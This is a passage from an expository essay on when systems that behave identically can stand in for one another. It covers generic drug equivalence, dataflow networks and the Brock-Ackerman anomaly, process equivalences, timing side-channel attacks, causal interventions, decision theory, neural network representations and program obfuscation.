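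The rule isn't transitive, so two generics can each pass as equivalent to a brand without being equivalent to each other. If one delivers 85% as much of a drug as the brand and another delivers 115%, both could pass in precise enough studies, but a patient who switched from the first to the second would get 35% more of the drug. *Potential problems and recommendations regarding substitution of generic antiepileptic drugs*, a review of epilepsy medicines, warns that two generics of the same brand may differ from each other, though it notes that the ratios of generics to brands are usually very close to 1.

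### The 300 mg bupropion tablet

Wellbutrin XL is an antidepressant whose tablets release the drug bupropion slowly. In December 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a generic version of the 300 mg tablet, Budeprion XL 300 mg, which Impax made and Teva sold. Nobody had compared the two 300 mg tablets in volunteers. The companies had tested the 150 mg tablets, and the FDA extrapolated from those results, as its guidance then allowed. The FDA's figures from the original comparison were:

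| Measure | Volunteers | Generic as a share of brand | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | Fasting | 98% | 91.9–104.4% |
| Total exposure | After a meal | 108% | 101.4–115.4% |
| Peak concentration | Fasting | 89% | 80.3–98.2% |
| Peak concentration | After a meal | 110% | 103.2–118.0% |

All four intervals lie between 80% and 125%, so the generic passed, although one came very close to the lower limit. Three of the four exclude 100%, so the generic would have failed if the rule required no significant difference, but the rule requires only that any difference be small enough.

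Soon after the approval, patients who had switched to the 300 mg generic began reporting that it didn't work as well. By 2008 there were hundreds of complaints, but the FDA reviewed the issue and said the drugs were essentially the same, according to *US says Teva antidepressant is ineffective* (Perrone, 2012). The agency asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet directly and to include patients who had complained. The companies began a study but stopped it in late 2011, saying they couldn't recruit enough of those patients.

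In 2010, the FDA decided to sponsor its own study with 24 healthy volunteers, and the results arrived in August 2012. According to FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* (2013), the generic did not match the brand in how fast bupropion reached the blood or in how much reached it. Perrone reported that the generic released the drug faster. In October 2012, the FDA announced that the tablets were not therapeutically equivalent. By then, the companies had stopped shipping the generic. The agency formally withdrew its approval in March 2013, as RAPS's *FDA Withdraws Approval for Impax's Budeprion after Bioequivalence Concerns Raised* (2013) reported.

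The results for 150 mg were correct, and the FDA left the 150 mg generic on the market. But the dose is an input, in the terms used here, and nobody had tested 300 mg. The mistake was to assume that two tablets that matched at one dose would match at another.

The FDA had approved four other 300 mg generics by the same extrapolation, and it now asked their makers for direct studies. In October 2013 it reported that three matched the brand and that the fourth, made by Watson, did not. Watson agreed to withdraw its tablet. The extrapolation was therefore correct for three of the five generics.

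## Replacing one system with another inside a larger system

Engineers who replace part of a machine or program expect the rest to work as before. They usually test the new part by itself, so they need to know whether a part that behaves identically to the old one on its own will also do so once it is installed. The larger system around a component is its **context**, and it may feed the component's own outputs back to it as inputs.

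If two deterministic boxes behave identically when tested alone, one can replace the other in a larger system that takes turns with it, and the system will behave the same. Suppose a relay reads the toggle box's dial and sends the box a 1 if the dial reads "even" and a 0 if it reads "odd". If someone replaces the toggle box with the tally box, the first reading is the same, so the relay sends the same symbol, so the next reading is the same, and so on. This holds for any relay, because a relay can only send a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the two boxes give the same readings for every such sequence.

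In many systems, however, the parts don't take turns. They run at their own speeds and leave messages for one another in queues.

### Kahn's networks

In 1974 the French computer scientist Gilles Kahn described a kind of network in which timing doesn't affect the results. Its parts, called processes, read values from input channels and write them to output channels. Each channel is a queue that keeps values in order, never loses one and never fills up. A process that tries to read from an empty channel has to wait for a value. It can't check whether a channel is empty or wait on two channels at once. Its outputs therefore depend on which values arrive on each channel, but not on when.

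Each process thus computes a function from input streams to output streams, and Kahn showed how to work out what the whole network does from these functions. Brock (1983), in *A Formal Model of Non-determinate Dataflow Computation*, gives the example of a network that keeps a running total. An adder takes one number from the input and one from a channel X, and sends out their sum. Another process puts a 0 on X and then copies every output of the adder onto X. The equations are:

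X = 0 followed by OUT

OUT = IN + X, number by number

If the input is 3, 1, 4, we can start with X and OUT empty and apply the two equations in turn:

| Pass | X | OUT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 8 |
| 4 | 0, 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

Further passes change nothing because the adder has no input left. In general, the network produces the least fixed point of its equations, meaning the shortest streams that satisfy all of them.

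The equations represent each process only by the function it computes. If an engineer replaces the adder with a slower one that works differently but computes the same function, the equations and their solution stay the same. In a network of this kind, any two processes that compute the same function are interchangeable, even if the network contains loops.

Abramsky (1989), in *A Generalized Kahn Principle for Abstract Asynchronous Networks*, points out that Kahn never proved that his equations match what such networks do step by step, although nobody seriously doubted it. Other researchers later proved it for various models, as in *A proof of the Kahn principle for input/output automata*. The result is plausible because one process can't interfere with another's next step. De Bruin and Nienhuys-Cheng, in *Towards a Proof of the Kahn Principle for Linear Dynamic Networks*, give the example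 of a program that splits into two processes, each about to write a 3 to a different channel. Either process may write first, and both orders lead to the same state. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) derives Kahn's result from this property, called confluence. The only exception is a run in which some process never gets its turn. Such a run may produce only the beginning of the correct output.

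### When the order of arrival matters

Some systems have to respond to timing. Brock imagines a deterministic computer system with one printer and two users, Alice and Zane. If Alice asks for the printer a week before Zane, her file should print first. But a deterministic system can't take the time of a request into account, so Alice would have to go first every time. If Zane asked first, he would have to wait for her request, perhaps forever.

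A process called a merge solves this problem. It has two input channels and passes on values from either as they arrive. If 5 and 6 arrive on one channel and 7 on the other, the output can be 5, 6, 7 or 5, 7, 6 or 7, 5, 6. A merge doesn't compute a function, but it has an **input-output relation**, which lists every possible output stream for each combination of input streams. Processes with the same relation aren't always interchangeable, although processes with the same function are in Kahn's networks.

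### The Brock-Ackerman anomaly

In 1981 Brock and his colleague William Ackerman published a counterexample. It consists of two boxes, each with a left input, a right input and one output. In both boxes, a copier on each input takes the first value that arrives, sends out two copies of it and ignores everything after that. A merge then combines the copies from both sides, and a gate lets the first two values through to the output. The boxes differ only in the gate:

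- In the **prompt box**, the gate passes each value on at once.
- In the **delayed box**, the gate holds the first value until the second arrives and then passes both on.

The delay doesn't affect the relation. If any input arrives at all, a copier turns it into two values, so the delayed gate always gets the second value it needs. For a value x on the left and a value y on the right, both boxes have the following relation:

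| Left input | Right input | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | nothing |
| x | nothing | x, x |
| nothing | y | y, y |
| x | y | x, x or x, y or y, x or y, y |

Now suppose an engineer connects the output back to the right input through a process that multiplies by five, and sends a single 1 to the left input. (Brock suggested acting this out with three pennies and two nickels.)

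In the prompt box, the copier produces 1, 1. The right side is still empty, so the merge has to pass on a 1, and the gate sends it out immediately. The loop turns this 1 into a 5 and delivers it to the right input, where the other copier produces 5, 5. The merge may now pass on either the remaining 1 or a 5, so the output is 1, 1 or 1, 5.

In the delayed box, the merge also passes on a 1, but the gate holds it. Nothing has come out yet, so nothing can come back through the loop, and the right input stays empty. The merge has to pass on the other 1, and the gate then sends out 1, 1. By the time a 5 reaches the right input, it can't affect the output, so the output is always 1, 1.

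The two boxes have the same input-output relation, but only the prompt box can produce 1, 5 in the loop. The property "can produce 1, 5 in this loop" is therefore not invariant under sameness of input-output relations, so the valid form of transfer does not cover it.

Robert Keller had already found a related difficulty. He considered a merge whose output is increased by one and fed back as its other input. If a 5 goes in, a 6 comes back. A merge that receives a 5 and a 6 from outside can output them in either order, so its relation includes the output 6, 5. In the loop, however, the 6 can't come out before the 5 that produced it. Brock replied that this shows only that the obvious rule for combining relations fails. A better rule might exclude 6, 5 by requiring that later outputs never change earlier ones. Brock's own example rules out any rule based only on the relations of the parts, because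 such a rule would have to give the same answer for both loops, even though they behave differently.

The problem arises even without strange components. The example uses only deterministic processes and a weak form of merge, so it applies to essentially any interesting class of nondeterministic networks, as Stark notes in *Compositional Relational Semantics for Indeterminate Dataflow Networks*.

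### Adding the missing order

The relation leaves out which outputs have to wait for which inputs. If someone outside sends a 1 to the left input and a 5 to the right, both boxes can output 1, 5. The prompt box can output the 1 before the 5 arrives, but the delayed box can't, because its gate waits for the 5. In the loop, the 5 doesn't exist until the 1 has come out, so with the delayed box each would have to come before the other.

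Brock's remedy was to add this information to the relation. Each entry, which he called a **scenario**, consists of the input streams, the output streams and a causal order, meaning a record of which values must come before others. To find out what a network can do, we take one scenario for each part and check that the values agree wherever two parts are connected. We then combine the causal orders and discard any combination in which a value would have to come before itself. Last, we drop the internal channels but keep any order they impose on the remaining values.

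For the loop with input 1, the values agree in two combinations. The box can output 1, 1 while receiving 5, 5 on the right, or it can output 1, 5 while receiving 5, 25. With the prompt box, both combinations are possible. With the delayed box, the second is circular, because the box can't output the 1 until it receives the 5, and it can't receive the 5 until it outputs the 1. Discarding that combination leaves only 1, 1, which is the correct answer. Brock proved that this method agrees with step-by-step execution in general.

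A tester can tell the boxes apart without opening them. He sends a 1 to the left input, waits for the first output, then sends a 5 to the right input. The prompt box will sometimes output the 5 next, but the delayed box never will. A record like Ashby's protocol, which lists all inputs and outputs in time order, would therefore distinguish the boxes. They match only if the tester keeps a separate list for each channel and discards the order between lists.

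Abramsky describes a model that uses time-ordered lists of events. He reports a proof that the model is fully abstract in a certain sense, meaning roughly that it distinguishes two networks only if they behave differently inside some larger system. This is true even though the lists seem to contain too much detail, since they put two events in order even if neither affects the other. Stark defines a richer kind of relation that also gives correct results for combined networks, though it isn't fully abstract.

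### Two vending machines

The anomaly requires queues and a feedback loop, but a similar problem can arise with just a vending machine and a customer. The British computer scientists Robin Milner and Tony Hoare studied processes that communicate by performing an action together, as a customer and a machine do when the customer presses a button that works.

After a coin drops into the **open machine**, the tea and coffee buttons both work. After a coin drops into the **locking machine**, the machine locks one of the two buttons at random, and only the other works. Each machine serves one customer and then stops.

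Two processes are **trace equivalent** if they allow the same sequences of actions. Both machines allow the empty sequence, "coin", "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so they are trace equivalent. But a customer who only drinks tea always gets it from the open machine, while the locking machine sometimes takes the coin and leaves the tea button locked.

An equivalence is a **congruence** if replacing a component of any larger system with an equivalent one always produces an equivalent system. Havelund and Larsen required this of the equivalence for their small language for parallel programs, so that anyone could infer that two programs are equivalent from the equivalence of their parts.

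Trace equivalence is a congruence for the usual ways of combining processes, so replacing a component with a trace equivalent one gives a trace equivalent system. Each machine, combined with the tea drinker, allows the empty sequence, "coin" and "coin, tea", so the combined systems are trace equivalent. But these sequences don't show whether a run can stop after "coin", so two trace equivalent systems may differ in whether they can get stuck.

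A stricter equivalence, called completed trace equivalence, also compares the sequences after which a run can stop. Alone, both machines can stop only after "coin, tea" or "coin, coffee", so they still match. With the tea drinker, the open machine can stop only after "coin, tea", while the locking machine can also stop after "coin". Completed trace equivalence is therefore not a congruence, and it fails in the same way that comparing input-output relations fails for Brock's boxes.

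Hoare, Stephen Brookes and Bill Roscoe proposed recording a process's failures. As Brock explains, a failure is a sequence of actions together with a set of actions that the process may refuse next. After "coin", the locking machine may refuse tea, but the open machine can't. Processes with the same failures remain equivalent when each is combined with the same customer, and if one combination can get stuck, the other can too.

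**Bisimulation** is stricter still. It requires a way of pairing the states of two processes that meets two conditions:

1. The starting states form a pair.
2. Whenever two states form a pair, each can match any action of the other with the same action, in such a way that the resulting states also form a pair.

The open and locking machines fail this test. After a coin, the open machine is in a state that allows both tea and coffee. The locking machine has no state to pair with it, because each of its states after a coin allows only one drink.

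Bisimulation can also distinguish machines that no customer could tell apart. Suppose two machines take a coin, drop a cup and then fill it with a randomly selected drink. One selects the drink when the coin drops, and the other when the cup drops. The two machines have the same failures, because after the coin both allow only the cup, and after the cup either machine may refuse tea or may refuse coffee. But no bisimulation relates them, because after the coin the second machine can still serve either drink, while the first can serve only the one it selected. To detect this difference, an experimenter would have to copy each machine just after the coin dropped and run all the copies. Copies of the first machine would always serve the same drink, but copies of the second might serve different ones.

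In 1990 the Dutch computer scientist Rob van Glabbeek arranged about a dozen such equivalences by how finely they distinguish processes. Trace equivalence is the coarsest and bisimulation the finest. These are the four discussed here:

| Equivalence | What has to match | Open and locking machines | Drink selected at coin or at cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | sequences of actions | equivalent | equivalent |
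| Completed trace | also where a run can stop | equivalent | equivalent |
| Failures | also what the process may refuse | different | equivalent |
| Bisimulation | each step, from paired states | different | different |

Processes that are equivalent in one row are equivalent in every row above it. Van Glabbeek's full ordering has branches because, for some pairs of equivalences, each distinguishes processes that the other does not.

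If each action can lead a process to only one next state, all four equivalences coincide. The sequence of actions so far then determines the state, so two processes that allow the same sequences must also match step by step. We can therefore use any of the four for deterministic boxes like the toggle box and the tally box.

Even a fine equivalence may fail to be a congruence if processes can take silent steps, which are internal changes invisible from outside. Suppose one process offers tea, and another takes a silent step and then offers tea. Bisimulation that ignores silent steps treats them as equivalent. If coffee is added as an alternative to each, the first process lets the customer have either drink, but the second may take its silent step before the customer does anything, and then coffee is no longer available. Milner fixed this by requiring that if one process can begin with a silent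 step, the other must be able to match it with at least one silent step.

### Timing attacks

If an equivalence is a congruence, equivalent components can replace each other in any context that uses only the agreed interface. A context that can observe something else may still behave differently after the replacement.

Suppose two programs each check a four-digit code and answer "yes" or "no". One compares the digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one. The other always compares all four before it answers. Both give the same answer for every code, but an attacker with an accurate clock can break the first program easily. He tries 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on until the answer takes slightly longer, which means the first digit is right. He then does the same for the next digit. He needs at most 40 attempts, but might need 10,000 to break the second program.

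In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that a similar weakness could reveal the secret keys of widely used encryption systems. Many of these systems raise a number y to a secret power x and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. A common method starts with 1 and goes through the binary digits of x, squaring the result at each digit and then multiplying by y if the digit is 1. If x is 11, or 1011 in binary, the results are y, y², y⁵ and y¹¹. The extra multiplications take time, so a key with many 1s usually takes longer than a key of the same length with few.

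The total time alone reveals at most roughly how many 1s x contains. Kocher found their positions by using the fact that multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. Suppose the attacker has timed many runs with known values of y and has worked out the first few digits of x. He guesses that the next digit is 1, calculates how long the extra multiplication would take for each y, and subtracts this from the total time for that run. If the guess is right, he has removed a source of variation, so the remaining times are less spread out. If it is wrong, he has subtracted the time of a multiplication that never happened, and the spread increases.

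Suppose 100 steps remain and their times vary independently, each with variance v, so the total has variance 100v. A right guess reduces this to 99v and a wrong one raises it to 101v. The difference is small, but the attacker can detect it with enough timings and then move on to the next digit.

Random delays slow the attack but don't prevent it. Kocher estimated that the number of timings an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the random variation. A better defence, called blinding, multiplies the input by a secret random number before the calculation and removes its effect afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which numbers the program is multiplying, so he can't predict how long each step should take. The program returns the same answers with or without blinding, so testing its answers wouldn't show whether the key was safe.

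In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh used a timing attack to extract private keys from a web server over a local network. An interface may also leave out outputs other than time, such as power use. In 1999 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that an attacker could find the key in a smart card by measuring how much electricity the card used, so a program that always takes the same time can still reveal its key.

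## Opening, altering or damaging the box

An attacker who times a program or measures its power use is only observing it. An engineer who opens the box can also force a part to take a chosen value, change a setting or cut a wire. Two boxes that give the same readings may respond differently to these changes. For example, the toggle box and the box with three copies of its bit respond differently when a technician flips one bit.

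### Two lamps

Suppose a sealed box has two lamps, X and Y. Once a minute, each lamp comes on (1) or stays off (0). Each is on half the time, and the two match in 80% of cases. Both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and X alone and Y alone are each on 10% of the time. Three different mechanisms would produce this record:

- In the **X-driven box**, a fair coin sets X, and a wire from X makes Y match it 80% of the time.
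- In the **Y-driven box**, a fair coin sets Y, and a wire from Y makes X match it 80% of the time.
- In the **common-cause box**, X always matches a hidden coin and Y matches the same coin 80% of the time. No wire connects the lamps.

Anyone who sees X come on should expect Y to be on with probability 0.8, whichever box it is. Suppose someone then opens the box and holds X on. This is an intervention, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines as fixing a variable from outside, which removes the influence of its usual causes. Causal theorists write this intervention as do(X = 1).

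| Box | Y on, given that X is seen on | Y on, after do(X = 1) | X on, after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-driven | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y-driven | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Common-cause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the Y-driven and common-cause boxes, holding X on doesn't affect the coin that controls Y, so Y is still on half the time. An observer can tell the three boxes apart by setting the lamps, but not just by watching them.

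This problem didn't arise with the parity boxes because the experimenter chose every input himself, so he had already recorded the effects of intervening. Here both lamps are outputs, and he has only seen what they do when nobody interferes.

For any mechanism that fits the record, the probability that Y is on after do(X = 1) lies between 0.4 and 0.9. X is on in half of all cases anyway, and holding it on changes nothing in those cases, which include the 40% of all cases in which both lamps are on. In the other half, Y might come on in anywhere from none to all of the cases, which adds between 0 and 0.5 to the probability.

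### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three layers. The lowest is about what we would see, the middle one is about what would happen if we did something, and the highest is about what would have happened if we had done something else. Each layer determines the ones below it, since watching is the same as running an experiment that changes nothing.

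Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the reverse almost never holds. They represent a system by a structural causal model, which consists of functions that set each variable from its causes and background factors, and the probabilities of those factors. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all such models, the facts at one layer don't settle all the facts at the layer above. "Almost all" here means that a model picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a similar result with a different definition of a negligible set of exceptions.

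The lamps illustrate the gap between seeing and doing. For the next gap, suppose that in a randomized trial, half the patients who take a pill lose their headache, and so do half of those who don't take it. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure every headache that would have lasted and prolong every one that would have gone away. Both possibilities give the same results in every trial of this kind, however large. But a patient who took the pill and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second.

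The theorem is about inference from data alone, but people usually know more than the data. If we know that X always comes on before Y and that the lamps have no common cause, we can infer from the record that holding X on would make Y come on 80% of the time. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a general way to use such knowledge. A researcher draws a graph of which variables may affect which, then uses rules called the do-calculus to turn some questions about interventions into questions about observed probabilities.

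For example, imagine that a brain lesion makes people want to smoke and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. (In reality, smoking does cause cancer.) Half the population has the lesion. Of those with it, 80% smoke and 10% get cancer. Of those without it, 20% smoke and 1% get cancer. Smokers then have a cancer risk of

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

and non-smokers have a risk of 2.8%. A researcher who can scan for the lesion, and knows that nothing else affects both smoking and cancer, can work out what would happen if everyone smoked. He takes the risk among smokers with the lesion and among smokers without it, and weights each by that group's share of the whole population:

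0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

The same calculation for non-smokers also gives 5.5%, so smoking makes no difference. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, the method would fail because there would be no smokers without the lesion to study.

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. If a sealed box must be one of the three lamp boxes, holding X on for long enough and then holding Y on will identify it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general procedure. It starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. It then repeatedly runs an experiment on which they disagree and discards the ones that predicted the wrong result, until the remaining candidates agree about every experiment up to a chosen cost. If the true model was in the original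 set, the remaining candidates correctly predict the results of all those experiments, including the ones nobody ran.

They tried this on networks that read images of three digits, in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the digit. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from shape-based answers 26% of the time, as often as colour-based answers would have. The procedure needed about 14 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. Its weakness is the assumption about the candidates. When a network bypassed a part that every candidate relied on, the certificate could be wrong without warning, and twenty extra random experiments exposed only 69% of the bad certificates.

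### The Lucas critique

Economists have relied on relations that held only until someone tried to use them. A. W. Phillips found in nearly a century of British data that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanent inflation. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas complained that this idea had gone from "obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy" (quoted in *Gears vs Behavior*, a LessWrong post).

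His objection was that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relation that justified it. For instance, suppose only unexpected inflation affects unemployment:

unemployment = 5% − ½ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect 2% inflation and actual inflation varies randomly around 2%, unemployment is 4% in a year with 4% inflation and 6% in a year with none. A statistician would find a stable relation between the two and might recommend 4% inflation every year. Unemployment would fall to 4% at first. But once people expected 4% inflation, they would set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment would go back to 5% while inflation stayed at 4%.

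Another model, in which inflation itself lowers unemployment, would fit the earlier years equally well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the new policy. Before the 1970s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had published models based on people's expectations, and predicted that the relation between inflation and unemployment would break down if people came to expect inflation. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Oil prices also rose sharply in those years, so the decade wasn't a clean experiment, but the combination was hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off.

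Lucas's argument implies that a statistical relation's past stability is weak evidence that it will hold once a government relies on it, not that every such relation will break. Models of individual decisions can also fail, because they too may leave out something that changes with the policy.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Evidential and causal decision theory are theories of rational choice that differ on whether someone making a decision should use the probabilities for seeing or for doing. Under evidential decision theory, he should weigh each outcome by its probability given that he chooses the action, P(outcome | action). Under causal decision theory, he should weigh it by how likely the action is to bring it about, which we can write as P(outcome | do(action)).

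The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known test case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A clear box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1 million in the closed box if and only if he predicted that the person would take only that box.

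According to evidential decision theory, the person should take one box, because that is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. According to causal decision theory, the person should take both, because the choice can't change whether the money is already there. If q is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

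Suppose a machine replaces the predictor and fills the closed box after the person has chosen, making a mistake 1% of the time. The conditional probabilities are the same as before, so evidential decision theory still recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory now recommends it too, because the choice affects whether the million is there.

The smoking lesion gives a similar pair. Suppose someone values smoking at $10,000 and considers cancer as bad as losing $1 million. Smokers' risk is 5.4 percentage points higher, which amounts to an expected loss of $54,000. Evidential decision theory counts this loss against smoking whether the lesion causes both smoking and cancer or smoking itself raises the risk from 2.8% to 8.2%. Causal decision theory counts it only in the second case.

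| Situation | Evidential advice | Causal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor has already filled the box | take one box | take both |
| Machine fills the box after the choice | take one box | take one box |
| Lesion causes smoking and cancer | don't smoke | smoke |
| Smoking causes cancer | don't smoke | don't smoke |

Evidential decision theory treats each pair of situations alike because the conditional probabilities match. Someone who follows it doesn't need to know the mechanism once they know those probabilities, but someone who follows causal decision theory still does.

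Defenders of one-boxing point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists reply that the two groups had different amounts in front of them. Nozick imagined that the chooser has a friend who can see into the closed box. Whatever it contains, the friend would want the chooser to take both boxes.

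The lesion seems to favour causal decision theory, since giving up cigarettes wouldn't remove a lesion. Ellery Eells and other philosophers answered that evidential decision theory doesn't forbid smoking here. If the lesion works by causing a craving, a person who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion. Suppose everyone with the lesion feels the craving and nobody else does. Then a person with the craving has a 10% risk whether he smokes or not, and evidential decision theory recommends smoking. This reply works only if people can detect whatever influences their choice. It doesn't help with a predictor whose evidence about a person is better than the person's own.

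The dispute is still open. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers can rarely compare the complete behaviour of two complicated systems and then interfere with their insides. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did so in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using small neural networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's complete behaviour across the grid.

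Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose the ones he liked, and the site produced new ones by randomly changing and combining the networks behind them. After many generations, one line produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layout and random connection strengths, called weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

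The two skull pictures looked the same, but varying one weight at a time had very different effects in the two networks. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight produced meaningless smears and usually broke the skull's symmetry. The researchers found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder apple network swung the stem from side to side.

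The researchers called the Picbreeder networks "unified" because one part of the network handled a regularity such as symmetry for the whole picture, and "factored" because separate features had separate controls. They called the trained networks "fractured" and "entangled". The trained networks might have been just as orderly but spread each feature over many weights, so the researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions. The contrast remained, both in this test and when they trained networks with a more common kind of artificial neuron.

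The evidence has limits. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, describes the trained butterfly as "nearly identical" to the original, so the networks aren't strictly equivalent. The comparison covers only three pictures. The researchers chose which weight changes to print, though they published all of them. Picbreeder's users had also spent generations choosing among random variations, which favours networks whose variations look good.

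It is also unclear how much the training method matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues found that gradient descent could produce partly orderly networks if the number of layers and the pattern of connections were right. In one case they repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more symmetrical parts. Other ways of removing the same number of weights didn't work. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the trained one, but it had no separate controls for the mouth or eyes.

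Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They report that GPT-3 (2020) could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. They acknowledge that GPT-4 might have had a single method of adding, or might only have learned enough separate methods to cover both cases. The skull shows that the second explanation is possible, but not that it is true of GPT-4.

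The two skulls matched at an interface that didn't include the weights, so the result doesn't conflict with anything that follows from their equivalence there. Whether such internal differences matter to experience is a question for theories of consciousness.

### What a program's text reveals

Reading a program without changing it can also reveal more than running it. Software companies would like to scramble their programs so that customers can run them but learn nothing more from the code. An ideal scrambler, or obfuscator, would turn any program into one that behaves the same way, isn't much larger or slower, and reveals only what a customer could efficiently learn by trying inputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

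Their proof constructs a function whose every program gives something away. In simplified form, someone picks two random strings of 100 bits, a key and a secret. The function has two modes:

- In **answer mode**, it takes a string. It returns the secret if the string is the key, and zeros otherwise.
- In **check mode**, it takes the text of a program and runs that program on the key for a limited time. It returns 1 if the result is the secret, and 0 otherwise.

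A decoy function has the same check mode, but its answer mode always returns zeros. A customer who can only try inputs has almost no chance of telling the two functions apart. He would have to guess the key, and trying all 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Check mode doesn't help, because he would need to write a program that turns the key into the secret, and he knows neither.

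A customer who has the program's text can tell the real function from the decoy in one step, by feeding that text, fixed in answer mode, to the program in check mode. The real function returns 1 and the decoy returns 0. He doesn't have to understand the text, so scrambling it makes no difference. Barak and his colleagues had to do more work to extend the argument to circuits, because a circuit's input may be too short to hold the circuit's own description.

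The text reveals a difference in behaviour, since the function and its decoy give different outputs for the key. Someone who has the text can find this difference quickly. Anyone who can only try inputs would need an impossibly long search to find it, so to them the two are computationally indistinguishable.

The theorem's proof uses a contrived function, so it doesn't rule out scrambling other programs without revealing their secrets. Cryptographers have since pursued a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under assumptions that many cryptographers consider plausible.

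### After the same lesson

Teaching a system also alters it. Suppose two boxes each take a number, drop any minus sign and multiply by a stored slope. The **one-slope box** uses the same slope for every number. The **two-slope box** uses one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones. All the slopes start at 1, so each input gets the same answer from both boxes. For example, both give 2 for either 2 or −2.

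A teacher now tells both boxes that the answer for 2 should be 1, and each box corrects the slope it used. Both boxes now return 1 for 2. But for −2, the one-slope box returns 1 and the two-slope box still returns 2.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a similar test on neural networks. They built one network by hand to compute the same function as these boxes, and used gradient descent to train others to compute it. Then they retrained every network on positive numbers only, first towards a slope of a quarter and then back to 1, and repeated this 20 times. The networks should have ended up where they started. The hand-built one nearly did, but the trained ones made much larger errors on negative numbers, which the retraining had not included.

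The hand-built network had an advantage only when the lessons changed the slope in small steps. When they taught a sawtooth pattern instead, it did no better than the others. The results with pictures were similar. After lessons that covered only part of a picture, the Picbreeder networks preserved the rest of it better than the trained networks did, but when the lesson was painting an X on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a great deal.

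In another test, Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to Picbreeder networks, with connections so weak that the pictures stayed the same. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during later training. An observer who saw only the pictures would have had no reason to expect this.

Whether such systems were ever equivalent depends on what counts as an input. If only questions count, the one-slope and two-slope boxes are equivalent until teaching begins. If lessons also count, the slopes are part of each box's state, and the boxes were never equivalent, because a lesson about 2 followed by a question about −2 would always have distinguished them.

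## When behaviour is evidence about mechanism

Often nobody can open a box or interfere with its parts. If a property isn't invariant, identical behaviour doesn't prove that two systems share it, but it can still be reasonable to infer that they do. Someone who finds that an unfamiliar pocket calculator multiplies correctly can infer that it contains a silicon chip, and will probably be right, because nearly all pocket calculators do.

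That confidence comes from knowledge about calculators in general. Similarly, the customer with a box from the warehouse of 90 toggle boxes and 10 tally boxes owes his odds of 9 to 1 to the warehouse's stock. No reading can change those odds, but a fact from outside the interface can. Suppose 1% of toggle boxes and 50% of tally boxes weigh more than a kilogram, and this box does. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a toggle box become

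9 × 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.18

or 9 to 50, so the customer should now be about 85% sure that he has a tally box.

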